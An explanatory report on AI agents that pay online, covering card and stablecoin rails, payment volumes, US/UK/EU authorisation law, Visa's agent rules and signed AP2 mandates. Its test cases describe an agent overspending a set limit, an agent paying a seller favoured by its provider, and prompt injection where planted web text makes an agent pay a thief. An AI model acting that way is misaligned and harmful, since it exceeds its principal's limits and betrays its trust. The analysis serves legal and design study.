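# AI agents that pay and contract online: which accountability functions they bypass or exploit

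## What holds an online payment to account, and how AI agents pay

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each step. Some agents now buy things for a person or firm, known as the principal. The principal says what it wants, and the agent searches, picks a seller, fills in the checkout page and pays. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, offer such agents to the public. Software developers also give agents small budgets to pay for data or computing power during a task.

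When an online purchase goes wrong, banks, card companies and courts have procedures for finding out what happened, returning the money and deciding who bears the loss. Most of these procedures were designed for a person who looks at a page and presses a button. Whether they still work when an AI agent makes the purchase depends on the procedure and on how the agent pays.

### One card purchase

A customer buys a $480 laptop from an online shop with a credit card. The bank that gave the customer the card is the issuer. The shop is the merchant, and the bank that collects card payments for it is the acquirer. A card network such as Visa or Mastercard carries messages and money between the two banks and writes the rules both have agreed to follow.

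The customer types in the card number. The merchant passes it to the acquirer along with the amount, and the acquirer sends a request across the network to the issuer. The issuer checks that the account is open, there is enough credit and the purchase doesn't look like fraud, then approves or declines the request, usually within seconds. Moving the money commonly takes another one to three business days, according to *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The issuer pays the acquirer, the acquirer credits the merchant minus fees, and the customer pays the issuer when the bill comes.

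*Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, the trade group for US retail banks, explains that the card networks have voluntarily added protections beyond what federal law requires. Cardholders owe nothing for unauthorised transactions and have extra rights to get their money back. Merchants fund these protections through interchange, a charge on each card sale.

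Six accountability functions exist so that someone has to answer and pay when an online payment goes wrong. They are authorisation, evidence, reversal, identification, adjudication and loss allocation.

Authorisation is the check that the account holder agreed to the payment. Bankers also use the word more narrowly, for the issuer's approval of a payment. An issuer that approves a purchase on a stolen card number has authorised it in the bankers' sense, even though the cardholder did not agree to it. From here on, "authorisation" means the customer's agreement.

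Evidence is the record that lets someone reconstruct the purchase later. The merchant keeps the order, the delivery address and the tracking number, and the issuer keeps the payment message and a note of any security check the customer passed.

Reversal sends the money back to the customer. Card networks do this mainly through chargebacks, which force the merchant's side to return the payment. Chargebacks work partly because the acquirer has a continuing contract with the merchant and can deduct the money from later sales.

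Identification ties each party to a real person or company. Banks must establish who their customers are, a duty called "know your customer" (KYC), and acquirers vet the merchants they sign up.

Adjudication means deciding a dispute when the customer and the merchant give conflicting accounts. Their banks first exchange documents under the network's rules. If the banks still disagree, the network can rule, and a court may hear the case after that.

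Loss allocation determines whether the customer, the issuer, the acquirer or the merchant bears the cost when, for example, a thief disappears with a laptop. Whoever expects to bear that cost has a reason to prevent the next theft.

These functions depend on one another. Without records, a chargeback dispute is the customer's word against the merchant's, and a customer who wins a ruling can't recover money from a merchant whom nobody can identify.

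### Bypass and exploit

An agent bypasses an accountability function when it transacts where that function does not operate. Suppose an agent pays $30 for a file of market data that never arrives. It paid in stablecoin, a crypto token meant to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar, using x402, an open protocol that lets software pay for a web resource within the web request. The Consumer Bankers Association notes that x402 payments settle instantly and have no mechanism for reversals or chargebacks. If the buyer complains to the seller, the seller can ignore the complaint. This can happen without anyone planning it, since the agent may simply have paid the way the seller asked.

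To exploit a function is to use it, or a gap in its rules, against its purpose. For example, a customer buys concert tickets by card, goes to the concert, and then tells the issuer that a stranger used the card. If the issuer believes this, it reverses the payment through the normal chargeback process, and the merchant loses both the seats and the money. The card industry calls this first-party fraud.

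Bypassing an accountability function and exploiting one call for different remedies. One remedy for a bypass is to extend the function to transactions that lack it. An exploit calls for tighter rules or better proof, but tighter rules can also cause honest claims to fail.

An agent may also bypass accountability on its principal's behalf through its choice of payment rail, the system that moves the money. At a Consumer Bankers Association symposium in autumn 2025, some of the bankers, technology companies and consumer advocates present worried about who makes that choice. An agent provider could set its agent to prefer whichever rail earns the provider more, or a merchant could offer a lower price for payment on a rail with no chargebacks. The customer might never learn of the trade-off. This was a worry about the future, but it could happen without a malfunction or a criminal.

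### Three ways an agent pays

A card network can issue a substitute card number, called a token, for an AI agent to use. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on November 13, 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, uses these tokens. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026), the user adds a card once. Before each purchase, the user sees the items, the total and the selected card, and approves with a security check such as Face ID or a fingerprint scan. This approval creates a record of what the user authorised the agent to buy. The network then supplies a token with its own number, security code and expiry date. The charge goes to the user's real card, but neither the agent nor the merchant receives that card's details.

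Because the underlying payment is still a card payment, the issuer, the network and the acquirer all remain involved. Users keep their card's existing protections for eligible disputes, such as one over a defective item. Sherri Haymond of Mastercard said that an agent's purchase should "strengthen, not bypass, the trust built into payments". That describes the design fairly, though Mastercard is one of the companies selling it.

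ChatGPT Wallet asks for a fingerprint every time, so for now the user delegates the shopping but not the final decision. The Consumer Bankers Association reserves the term "agentic payment" for cases where the customer has consented in advance, subject to conditions, and takes no part at the moment of payment. ChatGPT Wallet falls outside that definition. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, reports that OpenAI's goal is for agents eventually to have more control.

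**The customer's own login.** An agent can also pay by logging in as the customer. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, which uses a web browser as people do, by typing, clicking and scrolling. If a customer gives such an agent the password to a shopping account with a saved card, it can buy whatever the customer could, without needing prior agreement from any card company or bank.

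The merchant and the issuer then see what looks like the customer, because an ordinary card payment doesn't show that an agent made it. A bank's fraud software may still flag a purchase that starts far from the customer's home, according to the Consumer Bankers Association, and an agent often runs on a distant server. Steele reports that some retailers and service providers have banned agents from their sites.

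With a **crypto wallet**, the agent controls money directly. A developer loads the wallet with stablecoins, usually USDC, a dollar token issued by the company Circle, and the agent spends them without needing approval for each purchase. With x402, the seller's server answers a request with a price, and the agent's software sends back a signed payment.

Card payments are "pull" payments, in which the merchant's side asks for the money and the issuer decides. Klungness, Rosenthal and colleagues explain in *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?* that crypto payments are "push" payments, which the sender starts, and that developers can write spending limits into the code. The code does not supply an issuer with a duty to hear complaints afterwards. A blockchain, the shared ledger that records these transfers, also ties money to a cryptographic key. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) count that as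 an advantage in *A402*, since an agent may have no legal identity for a bank to check. Bankers and lawyers see it as a difficulty, and Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on agentic payments and the emerging regulatory landscape* (2026) lists the move from checking human identity to checking agent identity as a significant source of friction.

Visa and Mastercard are preparing for agents to pay in more than one way. Both belong to the foundation that looks after x402, and Visa's *Agentic Payments from the Ground Up* anticipates that many tasks will use cards and stablecoins at different points.

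### How much agents actually pay

At the start of December 2026, ChatGPT Wallet was three weeks old and open to US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, aged 18 or over, who held a US-issued card from one of the three partner companies. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, but these are only potential users of the wallet. Merchants must also stop their websites from accidentally blocking agents and adapt their fraud systems to recognise legitimate purchases. OpenAI has misjudged this market before. It launched Instant Checkout in the autumn of 2025 and quickly moved away from it, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026).

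Purchases that an agent makes through the customer's own login are even harder to count, because a successful one looks the same in the payment records as a purchase by the customer.

Most of the measured figures concern x402, because stablecoin payments are recorded on public ledgers. On Base, a blockchain incubated by the crypto exchange Coinbase, agents and other software had made about 1,500 x402 payments by the middle of 2025. By the third quarter of 2026, the total had passed 138 million, according to the analytics company Chainalysis, as cited in Grigera Naón (2026), *AI agents are on a shopping spree*. But more than 87% of the payments were for less than ten cents, an amount at which the fee on a card payment can exceed the price of the purchase.

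Payment counts are easy to inflate, though. The companies that relay x402 payments to the blockchain (facilitators) also pay the transaction fees, so a person with two wallets can send the same few dollars back and forth repeatedly at almost no cost. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often this happens, using 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, from the 280 days ending in June 2026. They grouped wallets that shared a funder or had suspiciously similar addresses, then checked whether each payment left its group.

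About 21% of the payments were fictitious, meaning that a wallet paid itself or the money went round a closed loop. Another 64% stayed inside a linked group. One operator spread $10,000 over 337 wallets in lots of $40 or $50 and had them make 31.6 million payments to its own collection address. That address sent 98% of what it received back to the original funder. Three wallets that paid almost nobody but themselves produced about a fifth of the entire count in a single month.

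Ling and colleagues acknowledge that some of the payments inside linked groups may be genuine, since a platform that holds wallets for many real users would produce a similar pattern. Independent commerce could therefore be anywhere from $188,000, the amount that reached a service they could name, to $20.3 million, the amount they could not prove was manufactured.

Even a real purchase may not come from an AI agent, because an ordinary scheduled script can make the same payment and leave the same record. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, written for the blockchain analytics firm TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) tried to separate agents' payments from scripts'. Hodge found $52.7 million in 198.9 million transactions across three blockchains since May 2025. Screening out self-payment, bulk flows and sellers with hardly any buyers removed about half the value, leaving $25.6 million. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of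 that, or about $150,000 to $1.9 million over about sixteen months, looked like the work of agents. The test treats a payer who always pays the same price as a script, and Hodge concedes that this may miss agents that repeatedly use a single service.

Jin and colleagues are more optimistic. They counted 11.6 million x402 payments on Base in a 30-day window, worth $639,049 in total, from 16,892 buyers to 84,314 sellers, and called it an active market. But they counted wallets without checking who controlled them, so their figures can't settle the question that Ling and colleagues raised. Their average payment, 5.5 cents, is probably more useful, since it shows that agents with crypto wallets mostly make very small purchases.

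Forecasts of agent purchases run to trillions of dollars, and nothing measured so far comes close to confirming them. LeoDex's *AI agents settle $73M on crypto rails, Keyrock report shows* reports two of them. The research firm Gartner projects that agents could handle $15 trillion of purchases by 2028, and the consultancy McKinsey projects $3 trillion to $5 trillion of retail sales through agents by 2030. The Consumer Bankers Association cites a third, from Boston Consulting Group, of $1.3 trillion in affected online commerce. That forecast accompanies a finding that 42% of consumers would let AI shop entirely on their behalf for at least one kind of product, which measures willingness rather than actual purchases. Gartner's figure is nearly 300,000 times everything Hodge found on x402 before any screening, though the forecast covers purchases on every payment rail and x402 is only one.

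### Five test cases

The Consumer Bankers Association illustrates an agent's job with the instruction to find and buy the best laptop under $500 for a 13-year-old. A version of that task, in which a person tells an agent to buy a laptop for at most $500, can go wrong in at least five ways.

- **Case A.** The agent buys an unsuitable laptop for $480. It kept to the price limit, the seller delivered what it advertised, and the customer is still stuck with the wrong machine.
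- **Case B.** The agent spends $740. The customer did ask for a laptop, and also set a limit that the agent broke.
- **Case C.** The agent pays $480 and the seller sends nothing. This could happen to any human shopper.
- **Case D.** Text planted on a web page makes the agent pay $480 to a thief. Security researchers call this prompt injection: the agent reads words that an outsider wrote and treats them as an instruction.
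- **Case E.** The agent buys the right laptop for $480. The customer keeps it, and denies ever authorising the purchase.

The agent is at fault in cases A and B, an outsider in C, and the customer in E. Case D involves both a thief and an agent that the thief tricked. Several of these cases can look the same to the issuer. The customers in B, D and E may all complain that they never agreed to the payment, and a standard card message contains the amount, the merchant and the card number, but not what the customer typed to the agent.

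## Authorisation: when an agent's payment counts as the customer's own

People generally don't have to pay for purchases they never agreed to. Whether a customer has legally agreed to an AI agent's purchase depends on the country and on whether the agent used a debit card, a credit card or a business account. Lawmakers wrote the main rules long before software could make purchases. Congress passed the Electronic Fund Transfer Act in 1978, when, as the Consumer Bankers Association notes, electronic payments were as new as agent purchases are now.

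### What US law counts as unauthorised

Regulation E carries out that Act and covers electronic transfers from consumer accounts, including debit card payments. Under the definition in the eCFR, the official online edition of US federal regulations, a transfer is unauthorised if it meets three conditions:

- a person other than the consumer initiated it;
- that person had no "actual authority to initiate the transfer";
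- the consumer "receives no benefit" from it.

Some transfers that meet all three conditions still don't count as unauthorised. The exclusion that matters most for AI agents covers transfers by anyone to whom the consumer has given an access device, until the consumer tells the bank that the person's transfers are no longer authorised. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) defines an access device as "a card, code, or other means of access to a consumer's account" that the consumer may use to initiate transfers.

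Suppose a woman gives her brother her debit card and PIN to buy $50 of groceries, and he spends $300. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, part of its official interpretation of the rule, a consumer is "fully liable for the transfers" when a family member or co-worker "exceeds the authority given". The woman is therefore liable for the whole $300, and the usual caps on a consumer's losses don't apply. She can prevent further losses by telling her bank that her brother may no longer use the card, but telling only her brother doesn't change her liability.

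However, a transfer is unauthorised if the person making it got the card or code through fraud or robbery. If a caller pretends to work for the bank and tricks the woman into revealing her PIN, any transfer the caller makes with it is unauthorised, even though she gave it out herself.

Under the benefit condition, a customer who gained from a payment can't call it unauthorised. The Consumer Bankers Association's white paper mistakenly lists a benefit to the consumer among the things that restore protection.

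Credit cards come under Regulation Z, which has a different test. A payment is authorised if the person who made it had "actual, implied, or apparent authority" to use the card. These terms come from the law on human agents. An office manager whose boss says "order some paper" has actual authority to buy paper and implied authority to pay for its delivery. Apparent authority depends on what the boss has led other people to believe. If the manager has ordered furniture from the same shop for years and the boss privately withdraws permission, the boss is still bound by the next order, because the shop had good reason to think nothing had changed.

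Whether the customer benefited matters for credit cards too. The Consumer Bankers Association cites a 2001 case in which a Connecticut appeals court rejected a cardholder's claim of unauthorised use. The cardholder had been getting $25 a month for letting someone else be a secondary user of the account, and that was enough to defeat the claim, even if a third person had made the charges.

Under both regulations the bank has to prove that a payment was authorised, which gives the customer an advantage when records are poor.

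Businesses have less protection. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a law firm's briefing, explains that Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, as state law, governs commercial payment orders and all wire transfers. A bank and its customer can agree in advance on a commercially reasonable security procedure. If the bank follows the procedure in good faith, the payment generally binds the customer even when nobody authorised it. A company that gives an agent the credentials to pass its bank's security checks will therefore find it hard to argue later that the agent lacked permission to make a payment.

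### The argument that the customer pays for the agent's mistakes

Applied to a debit card, the rules seem to leave the customer responsible for whatever the agent does. The argument runs as follows:

1. The agent is a person other than the customer.
2. The customer furnished the agent with an access device.
3. The customer gave the agent authority to make payments, and the agent exceeded it.
4. The customer had not told the bank to stop the agent's payments.
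5. The payment is therefore not unauthorised, and the customer is fully liable for it.

Lawyers disagree about how settled this is. Goodwin considers it largely settled between customer and bank. It says users who hand credentials to a third party, "human or AI", are responsible for what follows unless they told the bank to stop or the bank broke its own security procedures. The Consumer Bankers Association treats it as an open question whether giving an agent access triggers the exclusion at all. Another law firm, FBT Gibbons, takes a position between the two in *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*. In its example, an agent buys the wrong replacement filter at double the price. The firm writes that the payment may well count as authorised under current interpretations, but it calls this a gap in Regulation E that no regulator has addressed.

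Rejecting the claim that an agent is a person does not help the customer, even though that claim looks like the weakest step in the argument. Regulation E defines a person as a natural person or an organisation, such as a corporation or a partnership, and software is neither. But a transfer is only unauthorised if *a person* other than the consumer initiated it. If the agent is not a person, someone else must have initiated the payment. If the customer did, using the agent as a tool in the way people use a web browser, the payment is the customer's own. If the company running the agent did, the exclusion applies, because the company is legally a person and the customer gave it the card.

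Whether the customer furnished an access device is a much more serious question. A customer who types a banking password or debit card number into an agent's chat window has clearly furnished one. A network token, like the one ChatGPT Wallet uses for each purchase, is harder to classify because the agent never receives the real card number.

A bank would answer that the customer entered the card into a company's wallet so that the company's agent could spend from it, and that the token is only a safer way of passing on the same access. The customer could reply that an access device is something *the consumer* may use to initiate transfers, and that no consumer can use a token that only the network and the merchant handle. The customer could also point out that the network furnished the token.

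A token that works for one purchase is a little like a paper check whose numbers a merchant copies to take a single electronic payment. Under the CFPB's comments, a check used this way is not an access device, although Regulation E still covers the payment. The CFPB has not extended this idea to cards.

If the customer furnished no access device, the exclusion does not apply and the outcome depends on the three basic conditions, including the one about *actual* authority. An agent with a $500 limit has no actual authority to spend $740, so the customer could recover the money from the bank, provided the customer got no benefit from the purchase.

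The argument also assumes that the customer let the agent make payments of some kind. Suppose a customer gives an agent a shopping login to compare delivery charges and forbids it to buy anything, but it buys something anyway. The customer would rely on the CFPB's comment on exceeded authority, which covers a person to whom the consumer granted authority "to make transfers", because this customer granted none. The bank would rely on the exclusion in the regulation itself, which is broader because it requires only that the consumer furnished the device.

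A customer's notice to stop an agent's payments must reach the bank. Switching the agent off in its app or complaining to the agent provider does not count. Even after notice, the bank cannot easily block an agent that pays through the customer's own login, because its payments look like the customer's. The customer would probably need a new password and a new card number. A token with its own number is easier to shut off. Notice also comes too late for the purchase that prompted it.

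Regulation E has a category for payments that a consumer approves in advance, but most shopping doesn't fit it. These "preauthorised" transfers must recur at substantially regular intervals, as monthly bill payments do. An instruction to buy a laptop when the price falls below $500 involves one payment on an unknown date.

Goodwin's reading is stronger when the agent had the customer's debit card number or banking password and made a mistake. An overspending agent is similar enough to the overspending brother that a bank could rely on the CFPB's comment with some confidence. The reading is less convincing when the agent had only a token, or when a thief took control of the agent. Neither Goodwin nor FBT Gibbons cites a court decision about an AI agent's payment.

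### The unsuitable laptop, the overspend and the hijack

In case A, where the agent bought an unsuitable $480 laptop, the customer had left the choice to the agent. The agent therefore had actual authority, and the payment is authorised under both Regulation E and Regulation Z.

The customer's best reply is that the instruction contained an unspoken limit. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight exactly as specified, with one hour between planes for the passenger to clear customs and check the bags in again. The passenger could argue that nobody authorises an agent to buy a ticket that is useless in practice. Likewise, a customer who asked for a child's school laptop could argue that the agent wasn't authorised to buy one that can't run ordinary school software.

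This argument won't help the customer much against a bank that can use Regulation E's exclusion, since even a stated limit gives no protection there, let alone an unstated one. It could work better against the agent provider. Goodwin regards that dispute as the unresolved one, because the payment statutes don't cover it and the older common law of agency applies. The result would depend on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records survive. Credit card customers have a separate right to dispute charges for goods they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed, whether or not they authorised the payment.

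Case B, the $740 overspend, is a better test of authority. If the agent paid with a debit card number the customer had given it, the customer is liable for the full $740. Regulation E does not split the payment into an authorised $500 and an unauthorised $240.

With a credit card, the agent had no actual authority to spend more than $500, and authority is hard to imply when the customer has expressly refused it. The agent may still have had apparent authority, because the shop saw a valid card and no sign of a limit, and so had no reason to doubt the order. Goodwin thinks Regulation Z's broad standard arguably covers an agent in this position. The customer's claim would be stronger if the checkout data had included the $500 limit, because the shop could then hardly say it believed the customer had authorised a $740 order.

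Case B could also depend on whether the customer benefited from the payment. A customer who keeps the $740 laptop has received something for the money, and the Connecticut court's treatment of $25 a month suggests that the benefit need not be large. The customer would be in a better position if they sent the laptop back unopened.

A customer who approves each purchase, as ChatGPT Wallet requires, will find it much harder to argue that a payment was unauthorised. Someone who approves a $740 payment without reading the details has still given actual authority. Case B is mainly a problem with agents that buy on instructions given in advance.

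Prompt injection in case D can happen in two ways. In the first, the planted text makes the agent reveal the customer's debit card number, and a thief makes purchases with it. This version is easier to resolve because the thief is a person other than the consumer, has no authority, and brings the consumer no benefit. The customer gave the card number to the agent, not to the thief, so the exclusion for furnished devices should not apply.

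In the other version, the planted text makes the agent itself send $480 to the thief, who never sees the card number. The dispute is then about who "initiated" the payment.

A bank would compare the agent to an office assistant who is tricked into paying a fake invoice. Because the assistant had permission to pay bills, the employer bears the loss. The customer would compare the thief to a burglar who uses a password saved on someone's computer to send money. The owner stored the password there but did not furnish it to the burglar.

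Both comparisons are partly right, because the agent has permission to pay, as the assistant did, but is carrying out the thief's instructions. The burglar comparison fits better when the planted text dictates who gets the money and how much, and the payment has nothing to do with finding a laptop. If a thief instead sets up a convincing fake shop and the agent picks it as the best offer, the agent is doing its job badly, and the assistant is the closer match. The two cases can be difficult to tell apart afterwards, because in both the agent read text on a web page and then paid, and the bank received the same kind of payment message.

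The bank has another argument if the agent counts as the customer's own tool. A customer who is tricked by a fraudster into personally sending money has usually authorised the payment. The Consumer Bankers Association reports that payments between individuals have already exposed this gap in the 1978 Act. Case D falls into the same gap if fooling the agent is legally the same as fooling the customer.

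Regulation Z gives the customer somewhat better arguments in case D. Apparent authority protects people who reasonably believed that an agent had permission, and a thief who planted the instructions had no such belief. The card issuer might answer that it relied on the appearance of permission. The Consumer Bankers Association calls it "at best, unclear" whether letting an agent make purchases gives the agent the authority the regulation describes. It also raises, as an open question, how both regulations treat a compromised agent.

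### Visa's rules for agent platforms

Card networks also have reason to settle these questions. Their systems sort payments into two kinds: those the cardholder makes while taking part in the checkout, and those a merchant initiates later with the cardholder's prior permission, such as a monthly subscription. FBT Gibbons explains that an agent's purchase fits neither. The cardholder is absent when the agent pays, and if the agent chose the shop, the cardholder may never have dealt with it before, so the network may have no earlier purchase to link to the new one.

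Visa released a framework for agent payments on April 18, 2026, according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026). Goodwin says the rules require a company that lets users buy through AI agents to register with the network, verify that instructions came from the user, enforce controls that match what the user allowed, and keep records of each transaction. FBT Gibbons adds that the purchase must use a token supplied for the agent.

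Visa also makes the cardholder responsible for the agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction", according to a clause quoted in the newsletter of the software vendor TinyFish. TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed* also lists a requirement that the cardholder acknowledge this responsibility. Read literally, the clause makes the $740 laptop in case B the cardholder's own purchase, even though Visa required the agent provider to enforce the $500 limit and the provider failed to do so.

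The clause's effect depends on which protection the customer is claiming. Visa voluntarily promises customers no liability for unauthorised payments, so it can decide which payments that promise covers. But consumers cannot sign away their protections under the federal Electronic Fund Transfer Act. If a debit card payment meets Regulation E's definition of unauthorised, the customer keeps those protections regardless of the network's rules.

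The clause therefore matters most in a case like B, where federal law probably doesn't protect the debit card customer and the network's voluntary promise might otherwise have done so. In case D it doesn't settle the old dispute, because the parties would still have to decide whether a payment that a thief dictated was one of "the agent's actions".

The customer may still have a claim against the agent provider. Goodwin says that following the network's rules probably protects a provider from network penalties, but not from customers who sue for breach of contract or because the agent exceeded its authority. People at the Consumer Bankers Association's symposium doubted that many customers would bring such claims over small sums, given the legal costs and the arbitration clauses in most online terms of service.

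Mastercard's public transaction rules, by contrast, did not mention AI agents in spring 2026, according to FBT Gibbons, and the network was handling them through products such as Agent Pay. A bank deciding a dispute over an agent's Mastercard payment had to apply general rules that Mastercard wrote for other situations. Two customers whose agents made the same mistake could get different decisions because their cards were on different networks.

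### Consent in the UK and the EU

Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, which put an EU directive into British law, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it or to a series of payments that includes it. The payer must give that consent in the form, and by the procedure, agreed with the bank.

This test has no equivalent of the American exclusion for people to whom the customer furnished a card. If the agreed procedure is approval in a banking app, a customer who taps "approve" on the overpriced laptop in case B has consented. Consent is less clear if the agent passes the bank's checks by itself using the customer's password, because the bank received consent in the agreed form, but not from the payer. The bank could also argue that the customer broke the duty to keep security details safe, deliberately or through gross negligence, which can leave the customer with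 the loss even if the payment was unauthorised.

A spending limit has more force if the bank knows about it. If the customer and the bank have agreed that an agent may make a series of payments of up to £500 each, a payment of £740 is outside the customer's consent. But if the customer mentioned the limit only to the agent, the bank can say that the limit was never part of its agreement with the customer.

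Many agents will not get as far as this dispute, because UK and EU rules also require strong customer authentication. The payer usually has to prove their identity in two ways, such as with a password and a code sent to their phone. FBT Gibbons describes how this can block an agent that tries to pay by card. The bank's software checks up to 150 pieces of information about the device and how the buyer is using it. It detects a data-centre address and no typing rhythm, so it requires proof that a human is present. The agent can't provide a fingerprint or receive the text message, and the purchase fails. This blocks honest purchases as well as case D, and the protection disappears if the customer also gives the agent access to their text messages.

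Glenbrook's *What New Rules for Agentic AI in Payments Might Look Like* quotes the law firm Pinsent Masons as saying that strong customer authentication is poorly suited to agents that make many payments for one consumer. The firm expects new rules on consent and on who pays when an agent's mistake or a fraud causes a loss.

HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026), published on July 14, concedes that the UK's 2017 regulations "may not fully facilitate the use of agentic AI". It asks whether the provisions on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised payments need updating, but proposes no answers. The government had already committed to revoking the authentication regulations so that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, can write more flexible ones. More flexible rules would probably let more agents complete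 purchases, and banks would then have to face the question of consent more often.

Another Treasury proposal could be useful for agents, though it is meant for a different purpose. It would give licensed payment firms the right to lodge a mandate with a customer's bank, covering a series of future payments that the firm will initiate. If an agent provider worked through such a firm, the bank would know the limits the customer had agreed to and could refuse a payment that broke them.

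The consent rules do not protect someone whose agent pays in stablecoin, because the UK does not yet regulate stablecoins as a means of payment. The Treasury intends its new regime to cover stablecoins issued in the UK. It may later add some from countries whose rules it formally recognises, but other foreign stablecoins would remain outside the payment rules. The consent test might therefore not apply to an agent's purchase in a foreign-issued dollar token, even after the reform.

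The consultation closed on October 6, 2026, the date given in Skadden's *HM Treasury Proposes Major Overhaul of UK Payments Regulation* (2026). The EU has provisionally agreed to replace its payment rules, and the Treasury is asking which of the EU's changes Britain should adopt. In October, Buckingham Capital Consulting's *UK Payment Services Regulation 2026* (2026) reported that nothing had changed yet for payment firms. A British bank that receives a complaint about a £740 laptop bought by an agent must still decide it under the 2017 regulations.

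## Evidence: what a signed instruction to an agent can prove

A bank deciding whether a customer agreed to a payment rarely has direct proof, so it relies on the traces the purchase left. An AI agent leaves different traces than a person does.

### How an ordinary card dispute is settled

Suppose a cardholder says that a stranger used the card to buy a $480 laptop. The merchant finds that the order came from the same phone and internet address as three earlier purchases, none of which the cardholder disputed. The parcel went to the cardholder's home, and the courier has a photograph of it on the doorstep. None of this proves that the cardholder placed the order. But few thieves use the victim's phone and send the goods to the victim's house, so the bank will probably side with the merchant. If the cardholder says instead that the laptop never came, the courier's record matters most.

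The device is much weaker evidence when an agent makes the purchase. An agent that runs on its provider's servers may share an internet address with thousands of other customers' agents, so the bank can't tell from the address who gave the instruction. When a thief's planted text causes an agent in the customer's own browser to buy something, the purchase still comes from the customer's usual computer, so the device record counts against an innocent customer. The courier's photograph is still useful for a laptop, but not for a data file that the agent downloads.

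An agent also creates evidence that a human shopper doesn't: the instruction the customer typed, the pages the agent read and the steps it took. These could settle many disputes. But the agent provider usually holds them, and the provider may itself be to blame for the purchase.

### AP2's mandates

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025, partly to give merchants and banks evidence of their own. AP2 relies on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a principal allowed an agent to buy or pay. Software computes a digital signature from a document and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature was made with that secret key, and the check fails if even one character of the document has changed.

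The original version of AP2 had three mandates:

| Mandate | Contents | Who prepares and signs it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | The kind of product, permitted payment methods, an expiry time and the agent's restatement of the request in plain language | The agent prepares it and the customer signs | The merchant |
| Cart | The exact items, price, delivery address and any refund terms | The merchant prepares and signs it, then the customer signs | The merchant, and whoever decides a later dispute |
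| Payment | The amount and payment method, with a note that an agent took part and whether the customer was present | The agent prepares it and the customer authorises it | The payment processor, the card network and the issuer |

The intent mandate was for purchases made while the customer was away. If the request was too vague, the merchant could require the customer to come back and choose.

Version 0.2, which Google released in April 2026, rearranged these into two mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent buys, and a payment mandate covers how it pays. Each has an open form, which contains limits, and a closed form for one finished order. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes how an agent buys something in the customer's absence:

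1. The agent turns the request into limits, such as a list of acceptable laptops, the permitted shops and a $500 maximum.
2. A screen that no language model controls shows these limits to the customer, who approves them with a fingerprint or similar check. The customer's key signs the open mandates, which also contain the agent's own public key.
3. The customer leaves. The agent finds a laptop, and the merchant signs a checkout with the item and the price.
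4. The agent signs closed mandates for that checkout with its own key. Both contain a hash of the checkout, a short code that would change if anyone altered the order.
5. The merchant compares the order with the limits in the checkout mandate. The company that supplies the customer's payment details does the same with the payment mandate, and so does the card network if it is involved.
6. The merchant and its payment processor return signed receipts.

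In a dispute, someone can combine the mandates and receipts, recompute the hashes and see what each party accepted. But AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* does not specify how long companies must keep these records or how a bank would obtain them.

In March 2026, Mastercard unveiled a related format called Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google. It is compatible with AP2 but puts more weight on the cardholder's identity, which it links to the instruction and to the outcome of the transaction. AP2 is meant to work with any means of payment.

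Mandates have hardly been tested in real disputes yet. When Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) analysed version 0.2 of AP2 in *Beyond the Mandate*, they found no complete public deployment, so they built their own.

### What a signature establishes

A bank or court might want a record of an agent's purchase to prove three things:

- the customer really gave the instruction;
- the purchase matched the instruction;
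- nobody deceived the agent.

A signature is good evidence that the instruction was genuine, and much better evidence than the use of a familiar device, but it is not conclusive. Aviv and colleagues point out that a valid signature proves only that someone used the key. A thief may have stolen it, or the screen may have shown the customer something other than the text the key signed.

AP2 also allows a trusted agent provider to sign with its own key in place of the customer's. The signature is then the provider's statement that the customer approved. That statement may be true, but it is weak evidence when the customer blames the provider's agent for the purchase.

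Proving that an order matches an instruction requires a comparison as well as a signature. In case B, software can immediately detect that the signed $740 order exceeds the signed $500 limit. That would help a customer show that the agent, or the company running it, went wrong.

But software can only check limits written in a form it can test. Version 0.2 defines two kinds of limit for a checkout: which merchants the agent may use and which items it may buy. "Suitable for a 13-year-old" fits neither kind, so the agent has to translate it into a list of particular laptops. If the agent misunderstands, the mistake is already in the list when the customer signs. Developers can add new kinds of limit, but each one needs an exact rule for checking it.

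A purchase can also match the mandate and still cheat the customer. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, imagine an agent that must buy an item for less than $500. It finds the item at $425 and at $450, and pays $450 because its provider has a deal with the more expensive seller. A human agent who did this would break the duty of loyalty. The signatures would all be valid, the price would be within the limit, and the mandate would not record the cheaper offer. The only evidence would be in the log of offers the agent rejected, which belongs to the provider.

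A signature does not show whether someone deceived the agent. If the agent drafted the mandate after reading a dishonest web page, the signature would be just as valid. A victim could even be worse off with a signature than without one, because it makes the fraudulent transaction look properly authorized.

### Reused and mismatched mandates

A closed mandate is supposed to authorise one purchase. If a merchant's software accepts it twice, a customer who approved the purchase of one laptop may receive two and be charged for both. An agent that gets no reply from a shop may try again, so this can happen without fraud.

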